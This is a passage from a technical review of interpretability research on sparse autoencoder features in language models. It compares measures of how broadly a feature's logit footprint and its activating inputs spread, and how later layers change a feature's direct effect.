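input-side token entropy = −Σ_t π_t ln π_t

The input-side entropy has the same form as Duan's absolute-mass entropy, but its shares come from a corpus instead of the weights. It describes the tokens on which a feature fires, whereas Duan's measure describes the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. A feature that fires only on "(" has an input-side entropy of zero, however narrow or broad its output footprint is.

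The chance levels also differ. A footprint with no structure has an entropy close to ln V. If a feature fired at random positions, the tokens it fired on would have the entropy of the corpus's token frequencies, which is much lower because a few common tokens make up much of any text. For a feature that fires n times, this second entropy also can't exceed ln n, which is 3.9 for 50 firings. A rare feature can therefore look narrow just because the sample is small.

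*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) weights each firing by its strength and uses only the texts that activate the feature most. Weighting can change the result considerably. Suppose a feature fires 100 times on " density" with strength 10, and once on each of 100 other tokens with strength 1. Counting firings gives an entropy of 3.0, or 20 effective tokens. Weighting them by strength gives 0.72, or about two. Since weak activations tend to be the least specific, the weighted entropy better reflects what a feature does when its effect is largest.

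Low input-side entropy is not a sign of a better feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They called a feature stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. Both groups contain features with low and high entropy. The unstable features respond to punctuation, formatting and fragments of words, while the stable ones respond to anything from single words to concepts that many different words can express.

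The word "substring" appeared in the automatically generated explanations of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. Removing stable features also damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that compensates for unstable features firing less. On average, then, features tied to surface patterns were less reproducible and less important.

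Heap and colleagues compared SAEs trained on ordinary Pythia models with SAEs trained on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model received a description of each feature and had to identify which highlighted tokens activated it. In many settings, it did this about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. However, token entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones, whose features mostly fired on one or a few tokens.

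An SAE can find features that fire on one precise input even in an untrained model. Heap and colleagues suggest that such features reflect structure already present in the text. They also caution that token entropy doesn't directly measure how abstract a feature is.

Liu and Deng found that coherent footprints become more common in late layers, and Heap and colleagues found that features in late layers fire on the widest range of tokens. The two studies used different models, but their findings are plausible together. For example, a late feature that promotes closing brackets presumably fires on whatever words appear inside an open bracket.

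### Where the three properties come apart

A feature with a broad footprint can still have a short, accurate description. Bloom and Lin's feature 4467 raises tokens without a leading space, which make up 34% of GPT-2's vocabulary. Feature 89 raises all-capital tokens (5.5%), and feature 5382 raises verbs ending in "-ing" (3.7%).

A broad footprint makes a feature less specific in the sense that it limits how far the feature can narrow down the next token, even if the feature's rule is clear. If all tokens were equally likely, learning that the next one has no leading space would give about 1.5 bits of information, compared with 4.8 bits for learning that it is an "-ing" verb and 15.6 bits for learning exactly which token it is.

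**A narrow footprint can raise unrelated tokens.** Suppose GPT-2 small's unembedding vectors were random and equally long, and a decoder direction were the sum of the vectors for two unrelated words. The logit effect on each of these words would be about 20 times the typical size, and the footprint's excess kurtosis would be about 5.9. The excess kurtosis would be the same for two synonyms with equally distinct vectors.

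A feature with a narrow footprint may not represent a single concept. An SAE could merge two rare concepts into one feature, and glitch tokens produce a narrow footprint without any concept because their unembedding vectors are unusually long. Reading the list of affected tokens, or testing it for coherence, helps identify both cases.

A feature can respond to one specific input and still have an uninformative footprint. Liu and Deng found many such features in the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B. These features probably supply information to later layers instead of predicting the next token. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin leave open the role of features that interact weakly with the unembedding, but suggest that some may help predict tokens further ahead and others may affect the next token indirectly.

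A footprint with no clear pattern is usually Gaussian rather than flat. In three of Duan's four dictionaries, footprint lengths vary so little that, by Chebyshev's inequality, at most 4.5% of the sampled features could have footprints shorter than a tenth of the average. Most features therefore have some direct effect on the logits, although these lengths include a constant shift of all logits if W_U was not centred. A roughly Gaussian footprint of ordinary size gives little evidence about whether the feature is specific to one input.

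A feature for a single concept can respond to many spellings and languages. Templeton and colleagues tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every example it had the highest average activation of any feature. If a feature like this fired equally often on four tokens in English, its input-side entropy would be ln 4, or about 1.4. With four tokens in each of ten languages, the entropy would be ln 40, or about 3.7, although the feature would still respond only to the bridge.

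Similarly, on the output side, Liu and Deng's multilingual "your" feature spreads its effect over more tokens than an English-only feature would, but its meaning is no less specific.

For some concepts, token counts don't show how specific a feature is. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fires on "bar" when the code defines bar as addition, but not when the code defines it as multiplication. It also fires when bar only calls another function that adds. Programmers can give such a function any name, so the feature's token entropy over a large corpus should be high even though the concept is exact.

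### Token set enrichment

Entropy and kurtosis miss coherent groups of tokens because they ignore which tokens have which values. Bloom and Lin look for such groups with token set enrichment analysis, which they adapted from biology. Biologists use the original method to test whether a known set of genes, such as those involved in insulin signalling, tends to rank high or low in a sample. Bloom and Lin apply the same test to sets of tokens, ranked by their values in the feature's footprint.

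The method has four steps:

1. **Choose sets of tokens.** Bloom and Lin used 11. Five came from spelling rules, such as all 1,691 tokens made of digits. Four came from a program that tags parts of speech, and two were lists of the 300 most common boys' and girls' names in America.
2. **Score every feature against every set.** Walk down the ranked list from the most promoted token to the most suppressed, raising a running sum at each member of the set and lowering it at every other token.
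3. **Plot the scores and look for outliers.**
4. **Inspect those features.** Plot the footprint with members and non-members in different colours, then check which tokens the set fails to explain.

In the simplest version of the score, for a set S in a vocabulary of V tokens:

running sum after n tokens = (members among the first n) / |S| − (non-members among the first n) / (V − |S|)

enrichment score = the running sum at its greatest distance from zero

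Suppose a list has eight tokens and the set's three members rank first, second and fourth. The running sum goes through 0.33, 0.67, 0.47 and 0.80, then falls to zero. The score is 0.80, close to the maximum of 1. If the members were at the bottom of the list, the score would be negative.

This version uses only the order of the tokens, so adding a constant to the footprint or rescaling it doesn't change the score. It is also very sensitive to weak effects on large groups. If a feature raises all 1,873 "-ing" verbs by half a standard deviation in an otherwise Gaussian footprint, the excess kurtosis is about 0.002, too small to notice, but the enrichment score is about 0.20. If tokens were independent, a score of 0.04 would be significant at the 1% level.

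But related tokens tend to move together even for a random direction, so a threshold that assumes tokens are independent would produce many false positives. Random directions would be a better baseline here too. Biologists also correct for the number of tests, which matters here because Bloom and Lin scored 5,000 features against 11 sets. Of those 55,000 tests, about 550 would reach the 1% level by chance.

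Bloom and Lin considered it premature to calculate p-values or set a threshold, and used the scores only to find features worth inspecting. They kept only the 5,000 most skewed features. If they ranked by signed rather than absolute skewness, their search would have missed features with strongly negative skewness.

Feature 89 scored highly for all-capital tokens. Its activating texts supported this broad rule, because the feature improved predictions before longer all-capital tokens as well as two-letter ones. Feature 5382 had the highest score of all, for "-ing" verbs.

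Feature 2896 shows how a high score for a set of tokens can mislead. It scored highly for boys' names but not for girls' names, which suggests that it promotes male names. But those names were not its most promoted tokens. Titles such as "Mr" and less common names also ranked high, and its ten most suppressed tokens were strongly associated with women. In the texts Bloom and Lin examined, it often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his". The feature clearly relates to gender, but the set of boys' names captured only part of its output and did not show when it fires.

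A high score therefore shows that a set is related to the footprint, but the set may not be the best description of it. The best description is harder to identify when sets overlap. For example, feature 18006 scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, and telling the two apart would require looking at pairs such as "began" and "begun". The method's main limitation is that it can find only groups that someone has thought to include.

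### Splitting the unembedding into components

*Sparse Readout Prism* offers a way to find groups of tokens without listing them first. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of W_U instead of on activations, so each token's unembedding vector becomes a combination of shared components:

u_t = μ + Σ_j z_t,j g_j + ρ_t

The vector μ is the average row, g_j is the direction of component j, z_t,j is the amount of component j in token t, and ρ_t is the remainder. In the main experiments, each token uses at most 256 components from a dictionary 32 times as wide as the residual stream.

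The components can separate the senses of one token and capture a meaning shared by different tokens. The single row for "bug" contains some components related to insects and others related to software defects. "London" and its Chinese equivalent have separate rows that share a component. In one test on Qwen3.5-9B, two versions of the logit lens gave different predictions from the same internal state, one "London" and the other the Chinese word, but the same component contributed most to both scores.

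To test fidelity, the researchers reconstructed 8,009 differences between pairs of logits in six models. They counted a reconstruction as successful if it favoured the right token and its error was less than half the true difference. Success rates ranged from 71.6% to 81.2% across the models, which was 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points better than the best simpler method for each model. The median error over all the differences was 10.1%, compared with 28.9% for the strongest alternative.

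Replacing the whole unembedding matrix with its reconstruction was a harder test. With the largest dictionaries, the most likely token stayed the same in about 90% of cases for Ministral-3-8B but only 33% for Gemma-4-E2B, even though the Gemma reconstruction explained 83% of the variance in the rows. A good average fit to the unembedding vectors therefore doesn't guarantee accurate logits, so using the components to study footprints requires checking the logits directly.

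*Sparse Readout Prism* decomposes the scores of internal states and does not measure the dispersion of SAE features. Its equation does suggest a way to do so, although this is an inference and not a tested method. Taking the dot product of both sides with a decoder direction d gives:

r_t = d · μ + Σ_j z_t,j (d · g_j) + d · ρ_t

The first term is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The sum divides the rest of the footprint among components, so one could count the components a feature affects instead of the tokens. A feature that promotes one word in ten languages might then count as narrow, while one that promotes two unrelated words would affect at least two components.

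The dictionary for Qwen3.5-2B has 65,536 components in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so nearly every direction has a nonzero dot product with nearly every component. Counting the nonzero products would therefore make everything look broad, which is also the problem with absolute-mass entropy. Rewriting d as a combination of a few components might avoid this, if a good approximation exists.

The components also vary from one dictionary to another. A dictionary trained from a different random start recovered 72% to 75% of the related tokens on which two earlier dictionaries agreed, and one component could split into several. Even for a single logit or logit difference, 80% of the total contributions typically came from 65 to 107 components, depending on the model. A count of components would be meaningful only when compared with counts for other features, or for random directions, in the same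 dictionary.

### Describing a feature from its inputs or its outputs

If a footprint revealed what a feature responds to, a description based on its promoted tokens should also predict when it fires. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested this on thousands of SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small, and on neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model wrote descriptions from three kinds of evidence:

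- **MaxAct:** the texts that activate the feature most
- **VocabProj:** the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in its footprint
- **TokenChange:** the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is amplified on 32 short random texts

They then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and, separately, two random features while the model generated text. A judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

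MaxAct generally did better on the input test, and the two output-based methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, did better on the output test. For the residual-stream features of Gemma-2-2B, the output scores were 49.2% for MaxAct, 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. VocabProj did worse in early layers and improved with depth, as expected if early features act mainly through later layers.

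Ignoring the input lowered scores on the input test by different amounts. For the same Gemma features, descriptions based on both kinds of output evidence passed 53.1% of the time, only 3.5 points below MaxAct. For the Llama neurons, VocabProj reached 71.2%, compared with 85.6% for MaxAct. Tied embeddings may help explain the small gap in Gemma, but this comparison can't isolate the cause because it also mixes SAE features with neurons.

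Combining the footprint with the activating texts worked best. Compared with using the activating texts alone, it raised the input score from 56.6% to 66.9% for Gemma's residual-stream features, but only from 85.6% to 86.7% for the Llama neurons. A footprint can therefore contain useful information about the input, especially when a few activating texts fit several interpretations.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used the footprints to find inputs that activate "dead" features, which had never fired on the texts used to describe them. They built prompts from the tokens these features promote or suppress, and from descriptions based on those tokens. In Gemma's residual stream, 62% of the dead features fired on at least one prompt, compared with only 9.1% in its MLP layers. They tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, so a success shows that the feature can fire but doesn't show that the footprint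 identifies its usual input.

The input test is also fairly lenient. A description such as "animals" could pass the test for a feature that fires only on cats, as long as one of the five sentences mentions a cat. *FADE* (2025) similarly objects that the test misses several ways a description can fail to match a feature's activations. Using stricter measures, it reports the same trade-off, in which descriptions based on the unembedding match the feature's activations less well but its effects better.

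Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output tokens expressed a broader version of the input concept. For another 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation. One feature fires on texts about business competition and promotes words about war. Both descriptions are needed to see that it contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

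*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with a stricter input test. An AI agent described 250 residual-stream features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. An input description passed if at least 80% of the prompts that should activate the feature did so, and at least 80% of prompts about closely related concepts did not. For 215 of the 250 features, the agent found input and output descriptions that both passed.

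Only 29.3% of those features had the same meaning on the input and output sides. In 63.7%, the meanings differed but were related. For example, one feature fires on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The remaining 7.0% had no established connection between the two meanings. One feature in layer 0 fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

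These percentages depend on how strictly one defines "the same meaning". Liu and colleagues count a feature as changing meaning if it fires on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes", which others might call one legal theme. Their output descriptions also come from amplifying features in a running model, so they include effects through later layers that a footprint leaves out. Even so, many features in both studies fired on one clear concept and promoted another. So a coherent footprint is decent evidence of what a feature promotes but weak evidence of what makes it fire.

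Neither study sorted its features by how widely their effects spread over the vocabulary, so the link between a narrow footprint and a specific input remains untested. One could test it by drawing random features from a single layer, ranking each feature's excess kurtosis as a percentile among random directions, and comparing the percentiles with the features' scores on Anthropic's rubric. Repeating this in several layers, and in models with and without tied embeddings, would show where a narrow footprint is a useful sign of a specific input.

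## When the direct effect differs from the full effect

A footprint lists only a feature's direct effects on the logits. The feature also changes the output of later layers, which can strengthen, cancel or replace its direct effect. For a small change in the feature's activation, a single formula gives the full effect, and the footprint is one term in that formula.

### The full effect as a product of Jacobians

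Each block adds its output to the residual stream. If the stream entering a block changes by a small vector v, the stream leaving it changes by v + J v. Here J is the block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the block's output with respect to its input. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, chain these changes together for an SAE feature after layer ℓ of a model with L layers. Leaving out the final normalisation, the change in the logits per unit of activation is:

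W_U (I + J_M,L)(I + J_A,L) … (I + J_M,ℓ+1)(I + J_A,ℓ+1) d

The identity matrix I passes a vector on unchanged, while J_A,k and J_M,k are the Jacobians of the attention and MLP blocks in layer k. With only one later layer, multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

W_U d + W_U J_A d + W_U J_M d + W_U J_M J_A d

The first term is the footprint. The others are the effects through the attention block, through the MLP block, and through attention followed by the MLP.

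The full effect depends on the text because the Jacobians do. Each Jacobian has one row and one column per entry of the residual stream, so the formula covers only one token position. It leaves out the effects that attention carries to later positions.

Multiplying the formula by −f, where f is the activation, approximates the effect of removing the feature. Researchers accept an approximation because it takes much less computation when there are many features to test. For example, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) searches nearly 600,000 features of Pythia-70M for those that influence one chosen feature later in the model. Removing them one at a time would take a forward pass each, whereas the linear approximation takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them. The approximation can be inaccurate when the change is large, for example if removing a feature switches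 off a neuron that a small change would leave on.

### Later layers act on the feature

Many features influence the output mainly through attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, and copies information from the positions that match best. A feature that changes a query or a key therefore changes what the head copies, even if its direct effect on the logits is not concentrated on particular tokens.

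Liu and Deng looked for such features by multiplying each decoder direction by the next layer's query and key matrices. This let them simulate how much attention each feature, as a query, would give to every other feature as a key. They called a feature a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, it gave more than 95% of its attention to ten features. A "key hub" received, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten queries that attended to it most. Both kinds occurred at every depth in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

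They then removed each of these features on real prompts and compared the effect with that of removing a non-specialist that had a similar decoder length and was active at the same position. Removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing its partner, depending on the layer and model. For key hubs, the median ratio was between 9 and 37.

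Features without a coherent group of top tokens played a larger part in attention than features with one in most layers of both Gemma models, although there was a great deal of overlap between the two kinds of feature. In the early layers of Llama, where hardly any feature has a coherent footprint, features that respond to a particular input token could have higher attention weights than other features. An uninformative footprint therefore does not show that a feature has no effect on the model's computation.

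Lee and colleagues propose that each later layer responds to only a small part of a feature's direction. They took 1,000 features from each layer of GPT-2 small and calculated how every later layer responded to them. For each of the 66 pairs of layers, they fitted a linear map that could use only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. On features not used in the fitting, these maps explained more than half of the squared size of the responses.

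The column spaces of maps into the same later layer overlapped much more than those of maps into different layers. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that each layer has its own "channel" for reading features. But a map's column space contains the responses the layer writes. The part of a feature that the layer reads corresponds to the row space, so the overlap doesn't test the hypothesis directly.

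### Later layers erase or offset the feature

A later layer can also remove what an earlier component wrote. If it removes everything, J d = −d, so (I + J) d is zero and nothing reaches the output.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers and untied embeddings. They followed the output of one attention head in the first layer through the stream, using this measure:

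projection ratio = (a · b) / |b|²

If b is the head's output and a is the stream at a later point, a ratio of 1 means the output is still fully present, and 0 means none of it remains. The ratio stayed close to 1 until the third layer's attention block, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, together removing a median of 91% of the first head's output.

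To check that the six heads were responding to the first head, Janiak and colleagues removed its output from the part of their input that determines what they copy. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91.

Direct attribution was misleading for the erased head. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and according to direct attribution, this first-layer head favours "bottom" over "top". But the head's attributed contribution stayed about the same when Janiak and colleagues gave it unrelated text instead. On other texts, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of its apparent contribution on average. The direct effect of an SAE feature that carried this head's output would also be misleading, because it would favour "bottom" although most of the feature's contribution never reached the unembedding.

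Self-repair looks similar but only becomes visible when a researcher removes part of the model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer and found that another compensated. Suppose a feature directly adds 2.0 to a token's logit, and a later layer adds 1.4 more than usual when the feature is missing. Ablation then shows a full effect of only 0.6, even though the feature supplied 2.0 in the ordinary run.

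Under erasure, by contrast, the later layer cancels the feature's contribution even in the ordinary run. A Jacobian can't distinguish the two cases, because in both the later layer's output falls as the feature's contribution rises. Telling them apart requires looking at what the later layer writes when the feature is present.

The evidence from 2023 concerns heads and whole layers. Studies from 2026 measure the full effects of SAE features directly, but they don't separate erasure and self-repair from the other ways later layers respond.

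### Early layers and the tuned lens

Early layers may represent information in a different basis from the one the unembedding uses. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens to correct for this. For each layer, it learns a matrix A and a vector b, and applies the unembedding to A x + b instead of to the residual stream x. Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's prediction close to the model's final prediction, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

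The correction works well for whole residual streams. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it reduced the average divergence from 4.96 to 2.87 in GPT-2 small and from 10.46 to 3.36 in Gemma-3-1B. But when applied to decoder directions, it predicted which tokens a feature promotes no better than the plain footprint did. They attribute this to the fact that the lens is trained on dense streams, in which many features are active, while a single direction has a different length and structure.

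The vector b may contribute to the problem. It adds the same logits, W_U b, to every feature's result, as the LayerNorm bias would, and these can dominate the ranking if the decoder direction is short. Dropping b would remove this contribution but not the mismatch in A.

A fitted lens also reflects its training text. *Sparse Readout Prism* calls this "corpus conditionality" and applies the term to the tuned lens and the newer Jacobian lens, both of which fit a map to a corpus. A lens can do well by learning what the model usually predicts from a given state, which is not the same as the effect of one feature within that state.

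Another limitation for large models is the size of the full matrices, which would need more than 200 billion parameters for Llama-3-405B, according to *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026). The paper reduces this number with low-rank maps. It also extends the method from the residual stream to attention and MLP activations.

### Effects through the normalisation scale

Even in the last layer, the full effect can differ from the footprint, because a feature also changes σ, the scale of the final normalisation. Let x be the final stream and z_t the logit of token t. With RMSNorm and its gains folded into W_U, differentiating the logit gives:

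change in z_t per unit of activation = r_t / σ − z_t (d · x) / |x|²

The first term is the rescaled footprint. The second comes from the change in σ and is proportional to the token's existing logit. If d points partly along x, the second term pulls all logits towards zero and makes the model less certain.

A large activation can have this effect even if d is perpendicular to x. Suppose a feature adds a perpendicular vector half as long as x, and d has a dot product of zero with every token's unembedding vector. The footprint is then zero everywhere, but σ grows by a factor of √1.25, or about 12%. For three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, dividing the logits by this factor changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11.

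The entropy neurons that Gurnee and colleagues described in 2024 work this way. SAE features this extreme are probably uncommon, since few footprints are close to zero. The second term still applies to features with ordinary footprints, and it varies with the text.

### Removing features with coherent footprints

Liu and Deng tested whether removing a token-coherent feature, one that passes their three tests on its promoted tokens, changes the logits of those tokens. They drew 100 coherent features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they looked for a partner in the same layer that failed all three tests, was active at the same position of the same prompt, and had a decoder length within 5% of the coherent feature's. They found 51 to 99 such pairs per layer.

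Liu and Deng used the prompt that most activates the coherent feature, cut off at the token where the feature's activation peaks. They set each of the two features to zero in turn and recorded the absolute change in the logit of the token that the coherent feature promotes most. The table shows seven of the 16 layers.

| Model and layer | Pairs | Median change, coherent feature | Median change, partner | Pairs in which the coherent feature had the larger effect |
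|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 5 | 89 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 93 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 30 | 96 | 2.13 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 40 | 83 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 92 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 65 | 2.93 | 0.09 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 30 | 51 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for coherent features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for their partners. The coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. This is good evidence that later layers don't usually cancel a coherent feature's effect on its top token, at least on the text where the feature is most active.

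The comparison with the partners is less informative because it uses a token chosen for the coherent feature. A partner might have a large effect on its own top token, but Liu and Deng's logit measurements would not show it.

They also report the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after each removal, a measure that doesn't depend on a chosen token. Its median was 0.02 to 0.38 for coherent features and 0.0001 to 0.005 for their partners. This difference may not answer the objection, because the pairs were matched on decoder length but not on activation. The coherent feature was at its peak activation, while its partner only had to be active.

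For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so the entire gap could arise if the partners' contributions were about 4 to 28 times smaller, depending on the layer. Matching the pairs on activation times decoder length would show how much of the gap remains. The earlier comparisons of attention specialists with their partners have the same weakness, because they also match on decoder length.

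The test gives little evidence about dispersion in particular. Low top-100 entropy was only one of the three requirements for a coherent feature, so the similarity of the feature's top tokens could explain the result equally well. Isolating the effect of dispersion would require comparing low-entropy and high-entropy features whose top tokens are equally similar.

Liu and Deng also did not compare the measured change with the change predicted from the footprint, f r_t / σ. The difference would show how much later layers and the normalisation add or take away.

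*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) instead selects features by their input, choosing those that activate on a single vocabulary item. Among 3.9 million features from six models, these single-token features are concentrated in the earliest layers, such as layer 0 of GPT-2 small. Removing them produced 178 statistically significant falls in logits. An effect that starts so early can pass through nearly all of the model's layers, so these falls don't confirm that the features' direct effects match their full effects.

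### Whether the full effect is the same in every text

If the direct effect made up most of the full effect, removing a feature would change the logits in nearly the same direction every time, because the activation and σ change only the size of the direct effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests this in Gemma-2-2B, using three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. All three are on the residual stream after layer 12, about halfway through the model.

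For each text, they replaced the residual stream at one position with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers. They then repeated the run without the feature. The removal effect Δ is the difference between the two runs' logits, taken before Gemma's softcap. Neither run includes the reconstruction error, so the error doesn't count as part of the feature's effect.

They scaled each removal effect to length 1 and compared every pair of texts:

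agreement = average of cos(Δ_a, Δ_b) over all pairs of different texts a and b

An agreement of 1 means the effects all point the same way. To see what a lower value implies, suppose each effect is the sum of a fixed direct part of length 1 and an indirect part of length s, with the indirect parts perpendicular to the direct part and to each other. The agreement is then 1 / (1 + s²), which is 0.5 if both parts are equally long and 0.2 if the indirect part is twice as long.

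Hoang and colleagues call features with high agreement "directed rays". For the others, they checked whether the effects lay along one line in opposite directions, formed several clusters, or stayed within a few dimensions. They used at most 64 texts per feature and excluded features with fewer than eight usable effects.

One group of features came from a factual task in which the model names the country a city is in. Hoang and colleagues call these "value-like" because they expected the features to represent the same information in any text.

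| Value-like features | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with enough usable effects | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Directed rays | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Share with some other low-dimensional structure | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |

Directed rays made up about 1% of the features in the TopK SAE and less in the other two. Most of the other features had effects that were diffuse or fit none of the patterns.

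A second group, the "pointer-like" features, came from four tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier sequence. There were 239 selections across the SAEs and tasks, with some features selected for more than one task. Only three were directed rays, three had low-dimensional effects, 74 were diffuse, and 159 fitted no pattern.

These features were still important to the model. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, and the model has to label a new list. Removing nine TopK features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

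The result for pointer-like features partly follows from how Hoang and colleagues chose them. They required features to be active in at least 90% of a task's examples, whatever the answer was. A feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another should not be expected to favour a fixed set of tokens. The value-like features are a harder test of the single-direction view, and few of them fit it.

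Still, the counts depend on the cutoffs for each pattern, and they come from one layer of one model. Removing a feature can also add the same constant to every logit, which affects the cosines. Subtracting each effect's mean over the vocabulary would remove this constant and could raise or lower the agreement.

### Adding the indirect effects

Lee and colleagues use the Jacobian formula to describe SAE features. Their output-side method replaces the footprint W_U d with the full product and lists the 25 tokens with the highest values. They carry a single vector through the later layers, adding each block's response, which avoids building the large Jacobian matrices. This takes about as much compute as an ordinary pass through those layers.

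Because the Jacobians depend on the text, the method needs a sample of text, and Lee and colleagues used 32,768 tokens. Three different samples gave much the same lists for GPT-2 small. On average, 89% of the tokens that appeared in any of the three lists appeared in all of them.

A second, input-side method works backwards from the encoder vector through the earlier layers to the token embeddings. It searches for the tokens that would most increase the feature's activation if they replaced the current token.

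To test the output lists, the researchers amplified each feature after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and found the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. The output score is the share of these tokens that a method had listed. The table gives average scores for randomly chosen features.

| Model | Footprint | Tuned lens | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
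| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Including all paths helped in every model, but the gains were mostly small. In GPT-2 small, the average number of correct tokens rose from 3.1 to 3.8 out of 25. The gain was much larger on the input side, where multiplying the encoder vector directly by the embeddings found 0.7% to 7.8% of the tokens that activate a feature most, compared with 14.1% to 39.3% for the input-side method.

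The low output scores partly reflect how Lee and colleagues chose the 25 target tokens. They measured the change in a token's rank as a percentage of the vocabulary. A GPT-2 token that rises from 25,000th to 5,000th place gains 40 percentage points, while one that rises from 100th to first gains only 0.2. The target list can therefore consist of tokens the model is still unlikely to produce, and leave out the ones it now ranks first.

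The benefit of the indirect paths also depends on the feature's layer. Lee and colleagues compared three versions in four of Gemma-3-1B's 26 layers, using 100 features per layer and a smaller SAE than in the previous table. The middle version is the footprint plus the paths that pass through exactly one later block.

| Layer | Footprint | Paths through at most one block | All paths | Relative variance, all paths |
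|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.89 |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 0.20 |

At layer 7, the footprint includes hardly any of the tokens that the feature promotes. At layer 22, it does slightly better than either alternative, but differences this small may not appear in a larger sample.

The last column shows how much the calculated effect varies between contexts:

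relative variance = (average squared distance of the effects from their mean) / (average squared length of the effects)

The relative variance is 0 if the effect is always the same. A value of 0.89 means that the shared average accounts for only 11% of the squared size of the effects. The footprint's relative variance is always 0.

Lee and colleagues argue that this variation explains why adding more paths can make the prediction worse. Each product of several Jacobians adds variation, and the number of products grows quickly with the number of layers. Their simplified calculation treats each block's Jacobian as a single random number. If those numbers have mean zero and variance 0.1, then after 10 blocks the variance of the full product is 1.6 times that of the version with single-block paths. After 40 blocks, it is 11 times as large.

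### Consequences for measures of dispersion

A later layer can turn a broad direct effect into a narrow full effect, or the reverse. Suppose the eight-token model has one more layer after the SAE, with the Jacobian

J = [ −1  1 ; 1  −1 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Then I + J swaps the two entries of any vector. Feature Q's decoder direction, (0, 1), leaves the layer as (1, 0), which was the direction of feature P. Q's footprint still consists of four 1s and four −1s, with an excess kurtosis of −2. But its full effect is now one 7 and seven −1s, with an excess kurtosis of 3.14. The layer does the opposite to P, whose narrow footprint hides a broad full effect.

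Real models could produce both cases. A middle-layer feature that represents being inside a bracket might have no clear top tokens, but a late neuron might respond to it by promoting closing brackets. Conversely, an early feature in a model with tied embeddings might have a sharp direct effect on the token it recognises. Later layers might then erase that effect while using the information for something broader.

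How much of the footprint's shape survives depends on the size of the indirect effect. Suppose both parts average zero over the vocabulary and are independent, and the indirect part is s times as large as the direct part. If their excess kurtoses are K_direct and K_indirect, the full effect has:

excess kurtosis = (K_direct + s⁴ K_indirect) / (1 + s²)²

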